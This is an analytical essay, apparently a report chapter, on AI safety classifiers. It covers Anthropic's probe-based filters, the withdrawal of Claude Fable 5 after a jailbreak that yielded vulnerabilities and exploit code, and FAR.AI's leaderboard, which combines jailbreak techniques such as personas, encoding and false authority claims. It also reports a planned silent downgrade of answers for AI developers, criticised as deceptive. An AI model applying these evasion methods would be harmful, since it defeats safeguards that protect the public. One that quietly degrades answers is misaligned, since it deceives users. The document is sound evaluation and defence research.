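The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The weights *vₜ* add up to 1. The parameter τ controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1. For an exchange with only four positions and averaged scores of −4, −3, 2 and 3, the weights would be about 0.1%, 0.2%, 27% and 73%.

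In the conversation that turns to explosives, the opening paragraph now has almost no weight, so the probe can score it as harmless without a penalty as long as it detects the harm later. In a harmless conversation, most of the weight falls on whatever looked most suspicious, so a confident false alarm brings a large penalty. A streaming filter needs this because a single false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

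Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small first-stage classifier and almost as few as the larger second-stage one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. On these attacks, the probe's verdicts correlated less with the larger classifier's than the small classifier's did, so the probe was more likely to catch what the larger one missed. The researchers chose the best mix of scores using the same attacks they tested it on, which inflates the result, but an equal mix did nearly as well. The larger limitation is that the attacks were recorded, so no attacker could adapt to the probe.

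The production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, combines all these ideas. The probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system refuses about 0.05% of all exchanges, so the second stage clears roughly 99% of those it receives.

The probe's score decides whether an exchange is escalated and makes up more than half of the final score, so fooling the probe would help an attacker at both stages. Anthropic argues that this is difficult because a model's activations are harder to manipulate than its answers. A bounty on the finished system gave attackers a chance to test that claim. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

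### What the second generation improved

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows.

| System | Compute cost relative to the first generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
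| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The large saving in compute costs is plausible. If the first generation added 23.7% to Claude's compute costs, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

The refusal rate fell much less than Anthropic claims. Its announcement describes the new rate of 0.05% as "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system", which had a rate of 0.38%. But when the researchers re-tested the old design, they measured a rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%.

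The 0.38% is the *increase* in refusals over an unguarded Claude in 5,000 conversations, using classifiers for chemical weapons only. The 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that the new system flagged, using classifiers for all four kinds of weapon. For the re-test, the researchers also set the old design's thresholds so that it refused only 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Much of the apparent drop from 0.38% to 0.05% may therefore come from different thresholds and a different way of counting.

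The table also shows that the production system refused more than the exchange classifier or the cascade. The probe's extra false alarms on scientific questions might explain this, though the systems guarded different Claude models and handled different traffic. Nearly all of these refusals probably fall on harmless requests, because harmful ones are so rare. A rate of 0.05% is still very low, and Anthropic later chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5. But Cunningham and colleagues don't report how often the new system blocks graduate-level chemistry questions, so chemists can't tell whether it improves on the first generation's 26% error rate for such questions.

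### How strong the evidence of robustness is

The vulnerability rates in the table are imprecise because they are based on very few discoveries. If these discoveries are independent and occur at a constant rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which gives these 95% confidence intervals.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | 95% interval per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
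| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001–0.028 |

All four intervals overlap. Anthropic's announcement says that the exchange classifier "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half". If it were no better than the old design, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in four. For the production system, the equivalent probability is about one in seven.

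The evidence for the second generation is stronger when we pool its three systems, all of which process both sides of the conversation. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the new design about one time in 22. The new approach is probably more robust, but we can't rank the three new systems from these data.

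Even this calculation is generous, because the discoveries weren't independent. One skilled person may find several vulnerabilities, so the count can depend on who joins each bounty. For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The higher reward and extra information should have helped the attackers, which would make the new systems' results more impressive, but the new questions may have been harder. The rate also falls whenever attackers send more queries that have no chance of working.

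The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak needs similar caution. No attack in the bounty on the two-stage cascade got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants can therefore miss weaknesses that more determined attackers find. The bounty on the production system, which also produced no universal jailbreak, had about a third as many queries.

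Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have since used a fully automated method to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, as Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. They conclude that developers will struggle to stop such attacks by judging each exchange separately. But the method triggers many flags before it succeeds, so a developer that looks for patterns across requests may notice the attack while it is under way.

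## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn over a jailbreak and the stricter filter that followed

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to block questions about weapons, which few of its customers need to ask. In June 2026 it extended the same kind of filter to cybersecurity and most of biology so it could offer its most capable model to the public. Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew the model on a US government order, apparently because researchers had found a way around the filter. Anthropic re-released it on 1 July with a stricter filter that also blocked harmless programming work more often.

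### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a small group of organisations that defend or maintain critical software, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it launched the successor in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cyber safeguards lifted, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. The underlying model is the same, and Anthropic used two names because the safeguards differ.

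Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Because users still get a decent answer after a false positive, Anthropic can use a much stricter classifier than they would otherwise tolerate. The first stage of Anthropic's earlier cascade relied on similar reasoning, but a false alarm there only used a little extra computation, while a fallback also deprives the user of the better model's answer.

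Anthropic had planned another safeguard that users wouldn't have noticed. Fable 5 would give subtly worse answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling". The day after the launch, Anthropic announced that these requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead. Lambert welcomed the quick change in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* but thought it didn't fully restore trust. A silent downgrade can do more damage than a refusal because users may rely on the worse answer instead of looking elsewhere.

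Anthropic reported several pre-launch attempts to break the safeguards. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Other outside teams also found none that worked on long tasks, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. An unnamed partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, evading defences and developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

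These results suggest that casual attackers would fail, but they are weaker evidence about patient ones. The 30 public jailbreaks were a fixed list, and 1,000 hours is less than the roughly 1,736 hours that attackers spent on Anthropic's previous production classifiers. The Institute's partial success is probably the most informative result, because specialists achieved it in a short time and might have succeeded fully with more.

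Anthropic wrote that probably no one can completely rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone used them at scale. To help with this, it required all customers to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days.

### Whom the fallbacks affected

Anthropic says that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the remaining sessions, less than 5%, include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so the 5% figure is an upper limit on disruption, not a false positive rate. It also counts sessions, so a session with ten fallbacks counts the same as a session with one.

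The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show whom the blocks affect. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology or computer security, and every one falls back to Opus. Anthropic could then truthfully report that 97% of sessions have no fallback, even though biologists and security engineers would never get an answer from Fable 5 in their own field.

Outside testers found similar results, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

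Vals AI also tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The gap implies that Opus correctly answered about 38% of the whole set in Fable's place, so Fable refused at least that share. These are exam questions, so guardrails don't need to block them. Counting refusals as failures lowered Vals AI's overall index by only about 0.2 points, because most of the index covers subjects the classifiers don't target.

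Individual users had similar experiences. Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and was downgraded to Opus, though the same question soon worked normally. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus. CSO noted that, if other testers confirmed this, the classifiers might be reacting to the subject of cybersecurity instead of separating harmless from malicious uses. One expert's first trial is weak evidence, but Vals AI's results suggest the same problem.

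The fallback also worked less smoothly for developers than for app users. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been testing.

### Four kinds of cyber request

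After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block, sorted into four categories.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its security | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services that a company exposes to the internet | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
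| Benign use | Repairing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow |

A programmer who pastes in some code and asks Fable 5 to repair a known flaw should therefore get Fable's answer. A security consultant who asks it to break into a client's network should get a fallback, even with the client's written permission, because an intruder would make the same request and a classifier that processes only the conversation can't verify the permission. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows.

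The incident response and forensic work that Lee tried should count as benign under Anthropic's list, so his fallbacks look like false positives.

Anthropic treats a search for vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit, as low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaws, and as high-risk if normally only top experts could. This makes sense in principle, because withholding what attackers can get elsewhere mainly hinders defenders. But when someone asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in a program, neither the user nor the classifier can tell yet how well hidden they are. A search can also go from high-risk to low-risk when another developer releases a better model.

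Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by adding a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. For example, if all dangerous requests scored above 0.6 out of 1, Anthropic might set the blocking threshold at 0.3 instead of 0.6. People whose requests scored between 0.3 and 0.6 would then get fallbacks, although nearly all of them would mean no harm.

In return, the margin protects against jailbreaks that disguise a request. Suppose a jailbreak lowers any request's score by 0.25. A dangerous request that normally scores 0.7 would drop to 0.45, which gets past a threshold of 0.6 but not one of 0.3. A request to check a program for common mistakes might drop from 0.4 to 0.15 and get past the 0.3 threshold. The attacker would then have fooled the classifier but obtained only something harmless, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A jailbreak that lowers scores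 further could still get a dangerous request below 0.3.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any previous launch. It says it knew this would frustrate users, and that the alternative was to withhold the model's other abilities from everyone.

### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way past the model's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

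On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic, with immediate effect, not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, as the company explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the American defenders in Project Glasswing.

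Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials the following Monday. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could decide who would use it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

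Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The fullest explanation comes from an unnamed senior official cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the problem, saying the company had not taken seriously enough a request to fix it and had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A person close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Since both sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell which account is right. If the official's is, Anthropic might have avoided the order by responding differently to the jailbreak.

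The procedure also drew criticism. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, described the order as an apparently significant new use of export controls, with implications for other AI developers. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). Ten days before the export-control order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

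Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The demand is reasonable however serious the jailbreak was. On the day of the order, the company had received only verbal evidence, which is hard to check or contest.

### How much the jailbreak gave away

Anthropic's main defence is that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If Anthropic is right, foreign attackers could have got the same help from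 a Chinese model, so the export controls did not keep it from them.

These tests compare only what the technique had already produced. Fable 5 has Mythos 5's abilities behind its filter, so the same technique might have revealed flaws that no weaker model can find if it had been used on harder code. Ruling this out would require trying the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can discover and seeing whether the classifiers stop it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities beyond those of weaker models, but it gives results only for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

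Anthropic also says that the technique reached only into the safety margin, which fairly describes finding simple flaws but fits the exploit less well. The list Anthropic published after the model returned puts exploit development under high-risk dual use and says that Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, the classifiers missed something they should have caught, even if any model could have written this particular exploit. Anthropic judged the incident by what an attacker would gain from it, and the draft severity scale it then developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also counts this gain.

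Few judgements come from people outside the dispute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to jc-aiwiki (2026), a personal wiki that cites Reuters and Politico. They called the ability in question "a necessary capability in any model that is intended to write secure code". Their opinion supports Anthropic's view that the model was doing ordinary defensive work, but many of them presumably want to use such models, and an open letter can't replace a test of the technique.

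Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, so its praise for the original safeguards would be awkward for the government. However, the public has only Anthropic's account of this verdict and cannot see the tests behind it.

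In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop practically all new releases in the industry. Anthropic is right that every known guardrail has such weaknesses. But a government could apply a stricter standard only to models whose abilities, without safeguards, are as dangerous as Mythos 5's. Most releases would then be unaffected, and the question would be whether Fable 5's safeguards were strong enough for the abilities they had to contain.

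### A filter aimed at one technique

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, it says, the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to cyber jailbreaks in general or even to close variations on this one. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, guard models that recognised a published attack often missed it after the researchers reworded it. Anthropic's classifier may do better because the company designed it to detect a behaviour rather than particular wording, but Anthropic has given no results for altered versions of the technique.

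The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic admitted when it announced the fix. This was hard to avoid if the technique amounts to asking a model to read code and fix its flaws, because that resembles much of what programmers ask for every day. Anthropic didn't say how much more often this happened, so its customers could not weigh the false positives against the benefit of blocking a technique that Anthropic considered minor.

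The first figures for cybersecurity came in September with a successor model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. The announcement also described this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure because interventions include correct blocks too.

Part of the reduction came from a rule change: Anthropic now let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. This helps programmers as much as a more accurate classifier would, but it doesn't show that the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic was also allowing everyone to do most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to do. Requests for penetration testing (breaking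 into a system with permission to find its weaknesses), exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to an Opus model.

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable. The safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. A developer that widens the margin as its models become more capable has to keep improving its classifiers to prevent false positives from rising.

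### The August change to biology

Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic no longer thought it was enough to block questions about weapons. One reason was a test of predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The virus is harmless and useful in gene therapy, but the same skill might help someone design a dangerous one.

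Harmless and harmful biology are also hard to tell apart. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked everything connected with pathogens and toxins would block both kinds of work, but people could easily get around a filter that allowed requests because they stated a medical purpose.

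On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the filter (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on data produced from the revised text. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

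Raising the threshold would have been quicker but would also have let through more questions about dangerous viruses. Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and said doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical work.

In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The company didn't publish the rate before or after the change. If 95% of biology questions triggered a fallback at launch, which would fit "almost all", an 85% reduction would leave about 14%, or one in seven. If Anthropic had already loosened the filter before August, the remaining rate could be much lower.

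It is also unclear from the 85% figure who benefited. Suppose 85 of every 100 fallbacks affect people asking about their blood tests and the other 15 affect virologists. If the update removes only the first group, fallbacks drop by 85% and the virologists notice no change.

This invented example is close to what Anthropic intended. Fable 5 continued to pass questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still could not be used for professional biology research or drug development. In September, Anthropic repeated the 85% figure but applied it to harmless requests about basic biology and medicine, a narrower group than all biology-related fallbacks.

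Another successor, Fable 5.2, followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it had about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1. Anthropic has released only relative figures on these changes.

| Change | Cybersecurity | Biology | Compared with |
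|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's return, July | More false positives, no figure given | No change announced | Fable 5 at launch |
| Biology update, August | No change announced | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code | August's update carried over | Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 60% fewer blocks | About 40% fewer blocks | Fable 5.1 |

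Anthropic measured these reductions in different products and in different ways, so multiplying them gives a rough guess at best. By that calculation, cyber blocks would have fallen to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16% of Fable 5's level, and biology blocks to 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, or 9% of the level at launch. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but the reductions are not evidence of that, since a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less.

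Benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much the remaining blocks reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research tasks in November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes to Fable's safeguards. The gap understates how often the safeguards intervened, because an Opus model can complete many of the tasks diverted to it. A better measure would be the share of a fixed set of questions that each version refuses, such as the science exam that Vals AI used in June. Outsiders could repeat that test whenever Anthropic changes the filter.

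### Access for people whom Anthropic has checked

Anthropic offers trusted access to the Mythos version of the model for professionals whose work the classifiers block. At the June launch, only the Glasswing partners had this access. Anthropic also planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cyber safeguards still in place.

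By September Anthropic had set up two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program gave security teams certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic promised to add Mythos models soon. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gave researchers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development. It had enrolled its first participants, but only a set of US organisations then had access to Mythos 5.1.

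Most biologists therefore still had to wait. Around the same time, Anthropic introduced a plan for scientists, open to verified heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories, but told those working in biology and chemistry that they would still be limited to Opus models. Anthropic checked applicants' identity and position for this plan, whereas the life sciences programme was also meant to establish whether their work justified access to Fable's help with biology.

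By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. Claude Enterprise subscribers could also use it without joining the cyber programme, through Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and tracks fixes. In that product, Anthropic limits what people can do with the model instead of selecting who can use it. This is a sensible compromise for a common defensive task, but it doesn't help a consultant who needs to test a client's network or a student who wants to learn how.

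OpenAI also varies GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards by user, with stricter ones for accounts that look risky and looser ones for vetted defenders in its Daybreak Blue programme. If someone on an ordinary account asks for a forbidden exploit, Astra itself refuses or gives a limited answer, whereas Fable 5 would pass the question to an older model. For biology, OpenAI offers a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, after considering their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims, but the programme does little for those who work outside such an institution.

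## Testing four companies' safeguards with the same attacks

Anthropic compares Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1, and OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each company attacks its own models with its own questions, so these figures are little help in choosing between the companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies. It found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on most of the dangerous requests in a field. It found no such jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

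### From 67 techniques to 100 million attacks

Most jailbreaks combine several techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, with a few of their own. Of the 67, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside a story. Another 21 strengthen an attack without containing the request, for example by adding a persona or a false claim of authority. Another 17 change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image. The remaining six are fixed follow-up messages sent after the model's first answer.

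Each attack uses one of the 23 core strategies and any combination of the 21 optional additions, which gives about 48 million possibilities (23 × 2²¹). An attack can also include one change of form and one follow-up. After excluding incompatible combinations, the researchers counted more than 100 million possible attacks.

The researchers ran 1,500 of these attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500, favouring additions that tend to work. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly. The researchers rewrote most of the public material because developers often patch the exact prompts in circulation. They did not change any attack in response to a model's answers.

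### What counted as a reliable jailbreak

The researchers tried to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are plainly harmful, and the rest are technical requests that state no intent but ask for information with hardly any legitimate use. Two outside specialists reviewed each technical request, and they disagreed most about those on chemistry and explosives, where harmful knowledge overlaps with industrial knowledge.

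Three automated graders, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 for compliance, at least 0.75 for relevance, and at least 0.5 for the share of expected harmful content it contained. The researchers derived the expected content from answers by a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The third score therefore measures how much an answer's content overlaps with DeepSeek's, so a wrong answer could score well if DeepSeek had made the same mistake.

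To save money, the researchers first tried every attack on eight requests per field. Attacks that worked on at least four were tried on 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of these were tried on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and field. The first stage would rarely discard such an attack, because one that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

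Members of the team also labelled 600 answers by hand to check the graders. The graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the published counts are more likely too low than too high.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks for two models, none for the others

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
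|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

An attack counts once in this table even if it works in several fields. The expert's results are the most alarming, because 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one field and 46% were for Gemini, though none were tailored to either model. The random attacks succeeded in much the same places but less often, so experience mainly helped to exploit weaknesses that could also be found at random.

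FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two columns and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. They are distinct combinations, but many share techniques, so one fix could probably block a large number of them.

The costs in the table are the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Because an attacker needs only one, Timm and colleagues also estimated how much someone would spend to find the first, correcting for near-duplicates. These estimates range from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the field. The second method ranks the models in the same order but changes the order of the fields. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, presents cyber as Grok's weakest field, at $24, but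 cyber is the most expensive of the four fields in which Grok failed when costs are calculated by the second method. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

FAR.AI also claims in its announcement that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". That is wrong by FAR.AI's own criterion, because Grok 4.5, like Gemini, had no universal jailbreak in biology.

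Filters in front of the models probably explain much of this. When the researchers sent the biology requests without any jailbreak, Google's system blocked 97–100% before Gemini generated an answer, and xAI's blocked 81–83%. Neither system blocked any of the explosives or cyber requests. Comparing subjects within each model gives better evidence for the value of a separate filter than comparing companies, whose models differ in many other ways. Other defences can also work. OpenAI's system blocked no more than 3% of the plain chemistry requests before the model answered, and Sol still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry.

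The graders may also have missed some successful biology attacks, as they did with a third of the real successes in the hand-labelled biology sample. If they missed the same share here, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed. They can't have missed everything, since the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

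Without jailbreaks, the four models look almost equally safe, so testing only direct harmful requests would have missed nearly all of the difference between the companies. The researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded. Grok answered 15 requests, Gemini and Sol one each, and Fable 5 none.

### How much a zero proves

If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in the pool would work. In a pool of 100 million, up to about 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make that many less likely, but they don't change the statistical limit for the random pool.

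Timm and colleagues converted this limit into $14,200, which they describe as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. The figure is the same for Fable 5 and Sol in all five fields and for Grok and Gemini in biology, although the method is supposed to account for each model's prices. It also stays the same if the attacker skips the cheap first stage, even though skipping it makes the search about six to eleven times more expensive for Gemini. The figure therefore seems to reflect the size of FAR.AI's search more than the strength of any particular model.

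This version of the test also could not measure differences in robustness between models with no universal jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had none either. OpenAI claims that Astra is significantly more robust than Sol, but the test could not confirm that because Sol already had no universal jailbreaks.

### The Minimal Standard and the weakest available model

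FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. A model meets it if "no known or readily discoverable instance" of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including filters on inputs and outputs, probes on activations, and monitoring of the model's reasoning. They emphasise that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. They argue that a failure shows the developer has neglected defences its competitors already use.

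That is a sensible minimum, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly fall below it. But the 75% threshold makes it easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose two jailbreaks each work on 60% of the requests in a field, and their failures are independent. Neither counts as universal, but an attacker who tries the second whenever the first fails would get answers to 84% of the requests.

FAR.AI argues in its announcement that safety across the industry depends on the least protected models an attacker can reach. If Fable 5 refuses a request, the attacker can open an account with another company, so one developer's strong safeguards may only send the attacker elsewhere. FAR.AI hopes that a shared minimum standard would leave attackers without easy alternatives, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

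The argument is plausible, but the leaderboard doesn't test it. The researchers did not follow attackers from one model to another or measure how useful the answers were. If the model that complies is much less capable than the one that refused, the attacker gets less capable help. If it is nearly as capable, the strong safeguards do little more than delay the attacker, who may attract attention in the meantime by trying several services.

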